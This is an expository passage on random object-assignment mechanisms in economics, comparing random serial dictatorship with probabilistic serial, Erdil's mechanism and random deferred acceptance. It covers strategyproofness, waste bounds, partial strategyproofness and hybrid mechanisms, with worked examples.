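The second way to single out RSD, from *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025), is based on the probability of each complete assignment, not on how the mechanism is run. Suppose the agents' rankings change, but in no agent's ranking does an object move from below the one that agent gets in assignment μ to above it. Then μ is at least as attractive to everyone as before, and probabilistic monotonicity requires that the probability of drawing μ does not fall.

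RSD has this property. If a picking order leads to μ before the change, the object each agent picks is still the best one available at its turn after the change, so the same order still leads to μ.

Basteck proved that RSD is the only mechanism that is probabilistically monotonic and ex post efficient and treats equals equally. The theorem holds for any numbers of agents and objects, even when an object has several copies. Equal treatment here means that if two agents have the same ranking, swapping their objects gives an equally likely assignment.

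The proof relies on monotonicity, which implies that if an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in its ranking, the probability of any assignment that gives it some third object stays the same. Suppose another mechanism and RSD give different probabilities to an assignment μ. Both give probability zero to inefficient assignments, so μ is efficient and results from some order of picking. Let z be the object that the last agent gets. Everyone else prefers their own object to z, so they can all move z to the bottom of their rankings without changing the probability of μ under either mechanism. Repeating this with further objects makes the rankings more alike, until the two mechanisms can differ only over agents with identical rankings, which equal treatment rules out.

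### Why monotonicity demands more than strategyproofness

Strategyproofness limits how an agent's report affects that agent's own chance of getting an object, which is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that give the agent the object. Probabilistic monotonicity limits each of these probabilities separately. An agent's report may therefore shift probability among these assignments under a strategyproof mechanism, as long as the total still satisfies strategyproofness, but not under a monotonic one.

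Basteck gives a deterministic example with three agents. Agent 1 always gets its favourite object. If agent 1 ranks the other two in alphabetical order, agent 2 picks next, and otherwise agent 3 does. Suppose all three rank a, b, c. Agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c. If agent 1 instead reports a, c, b, it still gets a, but agent 3 gets b and agent 2 gets c. Agent 1 cannot gain by lying, so the mechanism is strategyproof. But the probability of the original assignment falls from one to zero, although every agent ranks its object in that assignment as high as before.

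In voting, strategyproofness and probabilistic monotonicity are equivalent if voters strictly rank all possible outcomes, because each outcome is then a separate item in everyone's ranking and no sum is involved. In an assignment problem, however, an agent is indifferent among all assignments that give it the same object, so strategyproofness does not restrict how its report affects the others.

Basteck also identifies what must be added to strategyproofness to single out RSD. If an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in its ranking and its chance of some object z stays the same, then the probability of each assignment that gives the agent z must also stay the same. This is much stronger than the non-bossiness Ben Zaquen and Holzman tested, which applies only if the agent's entire lottery is unchanged and concerns the table of probabilities rather than complete assignments.

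Probabilistic monotonicity also prevents a mechanism from using reported utilities. If the utilities change but the rankings stay the same, every assignment is at least as attractive under the new reports as under the old ones, and vice versa, so no probability can change. RSD therefore remains the only mechanism with the three properties even if agents report how strongly they prefer each object.

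### Averaging non-bossy mechanisms

Basteck's theorem explains why researchers kept finding that different mechanisms were equivalent to RSD. In 1998, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez showed that RSD gives the same probabilities as a market in which agents start with randomly assigned objects and trade in cycles until no group can gain by further exchange. Knuth had found the same result independently. Others proved similar equivalences for increasingly large classes of mechanisms. In the most general version, published in 2020, Bade proved that averaging any strategyproof, efficient and non-bossy deterministic mechanism over all relabellings of the agents gives RSD.

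A deterministic mechanism that is strategyproof and non-bossy is also monotonic, meaning that if it selects an assignment, it still selects it after that assignment becomes at least as attractive to everyone. Averaging turns this property into probabilistic monotonicity, keeps ex post efficiency and adds equal treatment. By Basteck's theorem, the averaged mechanism must therefore be RSD.

Non-bossiness is sufficient for this but not necessary. Basteck's alphabetical mechanism is bossy, since agent 1 can change who picks next without changing its own object. Averaging over all relabellings still gives RSD, because the other two agents are equally likely to pick next. Pycia and Troyan's theorem also covers this mechanism, because an obviously strategyproof game implements it.

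## Any strict ranking, with objects agents may refuse

Suppose agents may rank the objects in any strict order and may also refuse some of them. For example, a family may prefer a private school to some of the public ones, and a patient who needs a kidney may have to turn down certain donors. The impossibility theorems for strict rankings still hold on this larger domain. Refusals also create a new kind of loss, in which an object has some chance of staying unassigned even though an agent who would accept it has some chance of getting nothing. This cannot happen under an ex post efficient mechanism if every agent accepts every object, because then either every agent always gets an object or every object is always assigned.

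### An idle object and an agent who wants it

In their 2026 paper on waste, Basteck and Ehlers give an example with four agents and three objects. Agent 1 prefers a to c and refuses b, agent 2 prefers b to c and refuses a, and agents 3 and 4 both prefer b to a and refuse c.

Under RSD, c stays unassigned only if agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets b, which happens when they are the first two in the order (1234, 1243, 2134 and 2143). Agent 1 gets nothing only if the others take all three objects first, with agent 2 taking c. This happens in the orders 3241, 3421, 4231 and 4321. Each event therefore has probability 4/24 = 1/6.

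| RSD | a | b | c | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7/12 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1/12 |
| Agents 3 and 4, each | 5/24 | 1/3 | 0 | 11/24 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | |

The draws are wasteful only in combination, since agent 1 gets object a whenever object c is idle. In one draw, agents 2, 3 and 4 get c, b and a, and in another, agents 1 and 2 get a and b. The manager could replace this pair with one draw in which agents 1, 2 and 4 get c, b and a, and another in which agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, c and b. Agent 1 then gets c where it had nothing, and the other agents' chances stay the same.

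A mechanism can fail to serve as many agents as possible without being wasteful in this sense. Suppose agent 1 accepts only a, and agent 2 accepts both a and b but prefers a. Half the time, RSD gives a to agent 2, which leaves b unassigned and agent 1 with nothing. This is not waste, because agent 1 does not want b. Serving both agents for certain would require always giving agent 2 its second choice.

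PS is ordinally efficient, so it never wastes an object. In the four-agent example, it always assigns all three objects, and agents 1 and 2 each receive nothing with probability only 1/18. PS is strategyproof when agents share a ranking and have private deadlines, but not on this domain.

### A strategyproof improvement on RSD

*Strategy-proof stochastic assignment* (Erdil, 2014) showed that a strategyproof mechanism can recover some of what RSD wastes. The example again has four agents and three objects. Agents 2, 3 and 4 all rank c first. Agent 2 would also accept a, agent 3 would also accept b, and agent 4 would accept nothing else. If agent 1 prefers a but would also accept b, RSD leaves agent 1 with nothing in two of the 24 orders and leaves b unassigned in five.

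Erdil's mechanism differs from RSD only when agents 2 to 4 report exactly these rankings and agent 1 accepts both a and b. Agent 1 then gets an extra 2/24 chance of whichever of a and b it likes less.

| Agent 1 reports | RSD | Erdil's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 18/24 a, 4/24 b | 18/24 a, 6/24 b |
| b, a | 18/24 b, 4/24 a | 18/24 b, 6/24 a |
| c, a, b | 6/24 c, 12/24 a, 4/24 b | 6/24 c, 12/24 a, 6/24 b |
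| c, b, a | 6/24 c, 12/24 b, 4/24 a | 6/24 c, 12/24 b, 6/24 a |
| only a | 18/24 a | 18/24 a |

Agents 2 to 4 always get the same lotteries as under RSD, so they have no new reason to lie. If agent 1 prefers a but reports b first, the extra 2/24 is added to its chance of a, but its total chance of a falls from 18/24 to 6/24. An agent who accepts only a gains nothing by claiming to accept b as well, since this only adds some chance of b. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof and dominates RSD. It is still ex post efficient and still treats equals equally.

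The theorem of Basteck and Ehlers in the previous section rules out such improvements when every agent receives an object, but it covers only boundedly invariant mechanisms. Erdil's mechanism is not boundedly invariant. If agent 1 lists b and then a, agent 2 can cancel agent 1's extra chance of a by adding b to the bottom of its own list, below a.

### Why an improvement must assign more objects

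Erdil also proved that one strategyproof mechanism can dominate another only by assigning more objects. Zhang (2020), in *Strategy-proof allocation with outside option*, explains why. Consider strategyproof mechanisms that never assign an unacceptable object. If an agent who ranks a, b, c shortens its list to a, b, its chance of getting a or b stays the same, and this becomes its total chance of getting any object. The agent's whole lottery therefore follows from its total chances under the full list and the shortened ones. Zhang shows that one such mechanism dominates another exactly when it gives every agent at least as high a total chance at every profile, and some agent a higher one at some profile.

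The mechanism for four agents and two objects that dominated RSD in the previous section only reshuffled the objects, raising each agent's chance of its favourite from 5/12 to 1/2. That kind of gain is impossible if agents may refuse objects. Suppose one of the agents who prefer a now accepts only a. By strategyproofness, its chance of a stays at 5/12 under RSD and at 1/2 under the other mechanism. But RSD still always assigns both objects, because the other three agents accept either one, so the other mechanism can raise this agent's total chance of getting an object only by lowering another agent's.

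A mechanism is non-wasteful if, whenever an object might go unassigned, every agent is certain to get something it likes at least as much as that object. Erdil showed that no strategyproof mechanism dominates a non-wasteful strategyproof one. A dominating mechanism would have to give some agent a higher probability of getting an object that sometimes went unassigned, in place of something the agent likes less, which non-wastefulness rules out.

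### Fairness forces some waste

A serial dictatorship in a fixed order is strategyproof and non-wasteful, but it does not treat equals equally. Martini (2016), in *Strategy-proof and fair assignment is wasteful*, proved that no mechanism has all three properties, which answered a question Erdil had left open. Ordinal efficiency implies non-wastefulness, so on this domain the theorem strengthens Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility. Martini's theorem requires at least four agents and three objects, because RSD is non-wasteful in smaller markets.

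How much waste is unavoidable? Basteck and Ehlers measure it in two ways, each time taking the worst profile:

- Agent–object waste looks at one agent and one object the agent accepts. It is the smaller of the agent's chance of getting nothing and the object's chance of staying unassigned.
- Object waste looks at one object and all the agents who accept it. It is the smaller of the object's chance of staying unassigned and the sum of these agents' chances of getting nothing.

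They prove that with at least four agents and three objects, the first measure is at least 1/6 and the second at least 1/4 for every strategyproof mechanism that meets either of two sets of conditions. One set is equal treatment of equals and ex post efficiency. The other weakens efficiency to the requirement that no draw leaves both an agent and an object it accepts unassigned, and strengthens fairness to equal treatment of almost equals. Under this fairness condition, two agents must have the same chance of every object both accept if they rank all objects in the same order, including those they refuse, and their sets of acceptable objects differ by at most one object. RSD and PS both satisfy the fairness condition.

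| Measure | Lower bound | RSD attains it with |
|---|---|---|
| Agent–object waste | 1/6 | exactly four agents and at least three objects, or at least four agents and exactly three objects |
| Object waste | 1/4 | at least four agents and exactly three objects |

Neither this result nor Martini's theorem implies the other. Martini assumes only equal treatment of equals, but counts an object as wasted when an agent who prefers it sometimes gets a worse object, not only when the agent sometimes gets nothing. It is still open whether strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals alone rule out a mechanism with no agent–object waste.

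### The argument for one quarter

The bound of 1/4 comes from a profile in which agent 1 reports a, b, c, agent 2 reports c, b, a, agent 3 accepts only a, and agent 4 accepts only c. Under RSD, agent 1 gets a if it picks before agent 3, and agent 2 gets c if it picks before agent 4. Agents 1 and 2 both get their favourites with probability 1/4, which leaves b unassigned. With probability 1/4 neither gets its favourite, and only one of them can have b.

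Every strategyproof and ex post efficient mechanism that treats equals equally gives the same table here. The proof in Basteck and Ehlers can be arranged as a chain of four profiles ending at this one.

1. Let agents 1, 2 and 4 report a, b, c, while agent 3 accepts only a. If agent 3 also reported a, b, c, each agent would get 1/4 of a. Shortening its list does not change agent 3's share, so the other three get 1/4 of a, 1/3 of b and 1/3 of c each. Their total is 11/12.
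2. Let agent 4 report c, b, a instead. It accepts all three objects under both reports, so strategyproofness keeps its total at 11/12. Efficiency rules out a and b for agent 4, because whoever had the object it preferred would want to swap. It therefore gets 11/12 of c.
3. Let agent 4 shorten its list to c alone. It keeps 11/12 of c, which leaves 1/24 each for agents 1 and 2. They also get 1/3 of a and 1/2 of b each, so their totals are 7/8.
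4. Let agent 2 report c, b, a. Its total stays at 7/8. It shares c equally with agent 4 and efficiency rules out a, so it gets 1/2 of c and 3/8 of b.

By symmetry, agent 1 also gets 3/8 of b. Object b therefore goes unassigned with probability 1/4, and agents 1 and 2 each get nothing with probability 1/8. Giving agent 2 an object more often in the last profile would require giving agent 4 less of c in the second, and agent 4 could then raise its chance of getting an object by falsely ranking a first. The bound also holds in larger markets because the additional agents may find every object unacceptable and the additional objects may be unacceptable to everyone.

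The proof for 1/6 is much longer. It shows that in a variant of the first example, where agent 2 also accepts a as its last choice, no mechanism that meets either set of conditions can waste less on agent 1 and object c than RSD does.

### Minimal waste does not mean undominated

With four agents and three objects, RSD has the smallest possible worst-case agent–object waste, yet Erdil's mechanism dominates it. At Erdil's profile, agent 1 gets nothing with probability 1/12 and b is idle with probability 5/24, so RSD's waste on this pair is 1/12, half its maximum of 1/6. Erdil's mechanism removes that waste but assigns objects as RSD does at the profiles where RSD wastes 1/6. Its worst-case waste is therefore also 1/6, and this measure does not distinguish the two mechanisms.

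The measure does rule out some alternatives. Basteck and Ehlers reverse Erdil's adjustment: where Erdil gives agent 1 an extra 2/24 of its less preferred object, they take 3/24 away. Their mechanism is still strategyproof and ex post efficient and satisfies equal treatment of almost equals, but its agent–object waste is at least 5/24.

Neither measure limits the total waste in a large market. If a market consists of many separate groups like the one in the proof, then on average RSD leaves a quarter of an object idle in each group.

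### Random deferred acceptance

Random deferred acceptance (RDA) can waste less than RSD. The manager draws a separate random order of the agents for each object, and each agent applies to its favourite object. Each object provisionally goes to the applicant who comes first in that object's order. Rejected agents apply to their next acceptable object, where they may displace its provisional holder, and this repeats until no one is rejected. If the manager used the same order for every object, the result would be RSD.

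RDA is strategyproof and treats equals equally. In the first example, c stays idle only if agents 3 and 4 both come after agent 2 in the order for b and after agent 1 in the order for a. Each of these two events has probability 1/3, so c is idle with probability 1/9 instead of 1/6.

| RDA | a | b | c | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4/9 | 0 | 7/18 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
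| Agents 3 and 4, each | 5/18 | 1/3 | 0 | 7/18 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | |

Agents 1 and 2 do better under RSD, while agents 3 and 4 do better under RDA. With four agents and three objects, Basteck and Ehlers prove that RDA's agent–object waste is below 1/6 at every profile. But its object waste is at least 1/4 at some profiles. For example, suppose agent 1 accepts only a and c, in that order, agent 2 accepts only b and c, in that order, agent 3 accepts only a, and agent 4 accepts only b. Then RDA and RSD give the same assignment probabilities, and c goes unassigned with probability 1/4.

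The tradeoff is that RDA violates ex post efficiency and equal treatment of almost equals. Both failures occur in an example with three agents and two objects, where agent 1 accepts a and then b, agent 2 accepts only a, and agent 3 accepts b and then a. Suppose the order for a is 3, 2, 1, and agent 1 comes before agent 3 in the order for b. Agent 1 loses a to agent 2 and applies to b, where it displaces agent 3. Agent 3 then applies to a and displaces agent 2. Agent 1 ends up with b and agent 3 with a, although both would prefer to swap. These orders have probability 1/12 and lower agent 2's chance of a to 5/12. Agent 1's chance of a is 1/2, even though agents 1 and 2 rank the objects in the same order and differ only in whether they accept b.

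With four agents and three objects, RDA's three orders coincide with probability 1/576, and RDA then works exactly like RSD. Using Erdil's mechanism in those cases gives a strategyproof mechanism that dominates RDA. The choice between one order and several also depends on the manager's goal. Basteck and Ehlers note that simulations by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth favour a single order for giving agents their first choices, whereas separate orders do better on agent–object waste.

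## How far the probabilistic serial mechanism can be manipulated

PS is ordinally efficient and envy-free on the strict domain, but only with respect to reported rankings. It is strategyproof on some smaller domains, such as a shared ranking with private deadlines or with tiers of two. When any strict ranking is allowed, an agent can sometimes gain by lying. How serious this is depends on which agents gain, by how much, and whether they are likely to try.

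### A lie that pays

In the three-agent profile from the first section, agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. Suppose agent 1 reports b, a, c instead. All three agents now start on b and finish it at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 move on to a, which lasts until time 5/6, while agent 3 eats c. All three then share what remains of c.

| | Truth: a | Truth: b | Truth: c | Lie: a | Lie: b | Lie: c |
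|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If agent 1 values a at 1, b at u and c at 0, telling the truth gives an expected utility of 3/4 and the lie gives 1/2 + u/3. The lie therefore benefits agent 1 exactly when u is greater than 3/4.

The lie makes agent 1 less likely to get c and agent 3 more likely to get it. Because b runs out sooner, agent 3 gets 1/3 of it instead of 1/2. That leaves a total of 5/3 units of a and b for agents 1 and 2, up from 3/2. The lie also makes the outcome inefficient, because with probability 1/3 agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a, and each would rather have the other's object.

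### Why no lie is a sure gain

Agent 1 gives up some chance of its favourite object for a better chance of avoiding its worst. Every profitable lie under PS involves a similar trade-off, which is why PS is weakly strategyproof.

To see this, consider the first moment when a lying agent starts eating an object other than x, its true favorite among the objects left. Until then, the lie has changed nothing, and everything the agent prefers to x has run out. If the agent were honest, it would now eat x until x runs out or the procedure ends at time one.

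- If x would have lasted until time one, the honest agent would have spent all its remaining time on x, so any time spent elsewhere reduces its share.
- If x would have run out earlier, other agents must be eating it too, because one agent alone cannot finish an object before time one. While the liar is away, it helps to use up other objects, so the others reach x no later than before. When the liar returns, it has to share with them what it left behind, and it ends up with less of x.

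In both cases, the agent's chance of getting x or something better falls, so the lottery from lying cannot dominate the truthful one.

The argument requires each agent to stop eating once it has a total of one object. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* shows that an agent can gain by lying when agents may receive several objects. Suppose two agents divide four objects, agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, d. If both report truthfully, agent 1 gets all of a and half each of c and d. If agent 1 instead reports b, a, c, d, it first eats half of b. Agent 2 then moves on to c, which leaves all of a for agent 1. Agent 1 ends up with half of b instead of half of c, a sure gain, because it has enough time to eat a later without losing any of it.

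### How different the values must be

Weak strategyproofness gives an agent little practical guidance, since it only says that each lie fails for some utilities. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, proposed a condition that identifies agents who can safely be honest. Measure an agent's utilities from its last choice, so that the last choice is worth zero. For a number r between 0 and 1, the agent's utilities meet the condition if

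u(y) ≤ r · u(x) whenever the agent prefers x to y.

Each object must therefore be worth at most r times the one ranked just above it. A mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if truthful reporting maximizes the expected utility of every agent who meets this condition, whatever the others report. The largest r for which this holds is the mechanism's degree of strategyproofness. A higher degree covers more agents, and a degree of 1 is full strategyproofness.

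In the three-agent example, agent 1 gains nothing from this lie if u ≤ 3/4. Mennle and Seuken found that no other lie or preference profile gives a lower threshold, so the degree of strategyproofness of PS with three agents and three objects is exactly 3/4. An agent who values its second choice at no more than three quarters of its first can therefore report honestly without knowing anything about the others.

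With four agents and four objects, the degree falls to 1/2. To see why it cannot be higher, suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank b, c, d, a. If agent 1 is honest, it gets a, b, c and d with probabilities (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). If it reports b, a, c, d, the probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 1/12, 1/4). If agent 1 values a at 1, b at u, c at v and d at 0, lying raises its expected utility when 2u > 1 + v. When v is close to 0, a u just above 1/2 is enough. For example, an agent with values 10, 6, 1 and 0 raises its expected utility from 5.25 to about 5.42.

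The argument that PS is weakly strategyproof also shows that it has a positive degree. A lie that changes an agent's lottery must lower the agent's chance of some object x while leaving the chances of all better objects the same. In a market of a given size, there is a smallest amount δ by which any probability can change. The agent therefore loses at least δ of x and at best gets the next object, y, for certain. If y is worth no more than δ times x, the agent cannot gain by lying. Mennle and Seuken prove that a mechanism has a positive degree exactly when it is upper invariant and swap monotonic, the two parts of strategyproofness that PS satisfies.

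Agents who do not meet the condition may gain from lying, but usually not by much. In the three-agent example, agent 1's gain is u/3 − 1/4, which is always less than 1/12 of the value of its favourite. Its expected utility rises by at most a ninth. Wang proved in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that no lie can raise an agent's utility to more than 1.5 times what honesty gives it. This limit holds even for an agent who knows all the other reports and can find the best lie. In simulations, the average gain was very small.

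### Mixing RSD and PS

A manager who wants better incentives than PS offers and better efficiency than RSD can randomize between them, collecting the rankings and then using PS with probability β and RSD otherwise. Mennle and Seuken (2013) studied such mixtures in *Hybrid Mechanisms*.

In the three-agent example, agent 1's lie gives it (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) under RSD as well as under PS. The truth gives it a 5/6 chance of a under RSD and 3/4 under PS, so in the mixture its chance of a is 5/6 − β/12. The lie then pays only if

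u > 1 − β/4.

With β = 1/5, for instance, agent 1 gains from lying only if b is worth more than 95 percent of a. Lying hurts agent 1 under RSD because it replaces a 1/3 chance of a with a 1/3 chance of b. Even a small loss under RSD outweighs the gain under PS if the share of PS is low enough.

The efficiency gain is proportional to β wherever PS dominates RSD. In the four-agent profile where RSD leaves a trade unmade, each agent holds a 1/12 share of an object that it should exchange for its favourite. The mixture reduces this share to (1 − β)/12, so part of the trade remains unmade unless β = 1. The mixture is always ex post efficient because both of its parts are.

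Mennle and Seuken show that a mixture can reach any degree of strategyproofness below 1 with a positive share of the second mechanism if three conditions hold:

1. The first mechanism is strategyproof.
2. The second is upper invariant.
3. Whenever an agent swaps two neighbouring objects and its lottery changes under the second mechanism, its lottery also changes under the first.

Without the third condition, a lie might help an agent under the second mechanism without hurting it under the first, and then no share of the first could deter the lie. RSD and PS meet this condition. A swap changes the PS assignment only if both objects are still available when everything the agent likes better has run out. Mennle and Seuken prove that RSD then has some order in which the agent also chooses between those two objects on its turn.

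The Boston mechanism, which works like Harvard's 1977 housing rule, fails the third condition. In each round, unassigned agents apply for their next choice, even if that object has already gone. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d, e, f, and agents 3 to 6 rank c, b, f, d, a, e. Object c always goes in the first round, so an agent who is still unassigned in the third round wastes it by listing c third. If agent 1 swaps c and d, its chance of d rises from 7/30 to 2/5 and its 1/6 chance of e disappears, while its chances of a and b stay the same. The swap changes nothing under RSD, because c has always gone by the time agent 1 would want it. The lie is therefore a sure gain under any mixture of RSD and the Boston mechanism, however small the Boston mechanism's share.

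The next table shows how much of each mechanism a manager can mix with RSD when there are four agents and four objects, and the degree must be at least 0.75. The adaptive Boston mechanism lets agents skip objects that are already taken. Rank-value mechanisms maximize a score based on how highly agents rank the objects they get.

| Mixed with RSD | Meets the conditions | Largest share at degree 0.75 |
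|---|---|---|
| PS | yes | more than 30% |
| Adaptive Boston mechanism | yes | more than 17% |
| Boston mechanism | no | none in general |
| Rank-value mechanisms | no | none in general |

The first reductions in the degree of strategyproofness increase the allowable share of PS less than later ones do. With four agents and four objects, lowering the degree from 1 to 0.75 allows a PS share of a little over 30 percent, and lowering it further to 0.5 allows PS alone.

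The efficiency gain may also be rare. In *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, Hosseini, Larson and Cohen compared the two mechanisms at random preference profiles. In markets with equal numbers of agents and objects, the share of profiles at which PS dominated RSD fell towards zero as the market grew. The two mechanisms almost never gave the same assignment probabilities, and at most profiles some agents did better under RSD and others under PS. Mixing the mechanisms at such profiles helps some agents at the expense of others. With two objects and at least four agents, however, PS dominated RSD at most profiles.

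### Many copies of each object

Many objects come in several identical copies, like places at the same school. A single agent then has little effect on when an object runs out, so it has little reason to lie about its preferences.

The three-agent example can be enlarged to show this. Suppose there are k copies of each object and k agents with each of the three rankings. Honest agents get the same lotteries as before. If one agent of the first kind reports b, a, c, then b runs out at time k/(2k + 1), and the liar gets

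- a with probability (k + 2)/(4k + 2),
- b with probability k/(2k + 1).

Compared with the truth, it loses (4k − 1)/(8k + 4) of a and gains 4k/(8k + 4) of b. The lie therefore pays only if

u > 1 − 1/(4k).

The threshold is 3/4 with one copy, 7/8 with two and 39/40 with ten. An agent who values b at 0.9 gains from the lie with one or two copies, but not with three.

Kojima and Manea proved in *Incentives in the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism* (2010) that, for a fixed set of object types and a fixed utility function, an agent with that utility function does best by reporting honestly once there are enough copies of every type, whatever the others report. Mennle and Seuken's exact calculations for three and four object types also show that the degree of strategyproofness rises with the size of the market. They report that Abächerli proved in a 2017 master's thesis that this degree converges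 to 1.

By Che and Kojima's convergence theorem of the same year, the manipulability of PS and the inefficiency of RSD both disappear in the limit as the number of copies of each object grows. This happens because an agent's place in RSD's random order plays the same role as time in PS. Under RSD, agents who choose early find every object available, and those who choose after object a has run out must take something else. With many copies, object a runs out after nearly the same fraction of agents have chosen in every draw, and this fraction is close to the time at which it runs out under PS. In the enlarged example, an agent of the first kind gets object a with probability 3/4 under PS, however many copies there are, while under RSD the probability falls from 5/6 towards 3/4 as copies are added.

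Data on public school assignment in New York City gave a similar result. According to Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, Pathak used these data to compare the two mechanisms and found that many students received a better lottery under PS, but the difference in efficiency was small.

These theorems leave several cases open to manipulation:

- **Many different objects.** A market can be large without having many copies of anything. Suppose a dormitory has 1,000 separate groups like the original three agents, and each group ranks its own three rooms above all others. The groups never compete, so agent 1's lie has the same effect as in a market of three.
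- **Near-indifference.** The number of copies needed depends on the agent's utilities. With any finite number of copies in the enlarged example, an agent who values b almost as much as a still gains, though only slightly.
- **Coordinated lies.** If all k agents of the first kind report b, a, c, each gets (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), as in the small market. They all gain if u exceeds 3/4, however large k is. But when k is large, each of them would do better still by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly.
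- **Several objects per agent.** The example with two agents and four objects shows that a lie can then be a sure gain.

### How often lies pay, and whether people tell them

Hosseini, Larson and Cohen also measured how often PS can be manipulated when each object has only one copy. For each pair of agent and object counts, they drew 1,000 profiles, with all rankings equally likely. They counted a profile as manipulable if at least one agent could gain by lying under some utilities consistent with its ranking. No profiles were manipulable with two objects, but almost 100 percent were with more than five agents and more than five objects.

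This count includes any profile in which at least one agent has a profitable lie, and larger markets have more agents and more possible lies. The lie may be profitable only for utilities that few people have, such as near-indifference between two objects, and the agent must know what the others will report. The result is therefore compatible with Wang's finding that average gains are small. When there were more objects than agents, so that agents could receive several, the share of profiles with a sure gain also approached 100 percent as the surplus of objects grew. This is a more serious problem because such a lie benefits the agent whatever their utilities are.

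An agent can gain by lying under PS even when PS and RSD give the same assignment probabilities for truthful reports. If agents 1 and 3 rank b, c, a and agent 2 ranks c, a, b, both mechanisms give agent 1 object b with probability 1/2, c with probability 1/6 and a with probability 1/3. Under PS, agent 1 can report c, b, a and get b with probability 1/4, c with probability 1/2 and a with probability 1/4. If agent 1 values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0, this lie raises its expected utility from 6.5 to 7. Under RSD, the same lie lowers it to about 6.17. Hosseini, Larson and Cohen conclude that RSD may often be the more suitable mechanism, especially when there are at least as many objects as agents.

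In *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014) tested whether people find such lies in the laboratory. They gave subjects simple assignment problems under PS, only some of which gave them a reason to misreport. Subjects seldom misreported where misreporting was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no subject could gain by changing their own report alone. But they made a significant number of false reports where lying brought no benefit.

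The subjects therefore did not behave as the theory of incentives predicts. Profitable lies may be less common than the computations suggest, because people miss them. But a manager cannot count on honest reports even where honesty is best, and false reports can make the PS assignment inefficient whether or not the liar gains.

Strategyproofness does not remove such mistakes either. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) compared RSD with an equivalent mechanism, also strategyproof, in which agents trade randomly assigned objects in cycles. RSD did better in the laboratory because more subjects reported truthfully. Subjects with very high or very low ability to reason through hypothetical cases were the most likely to report truthfully.
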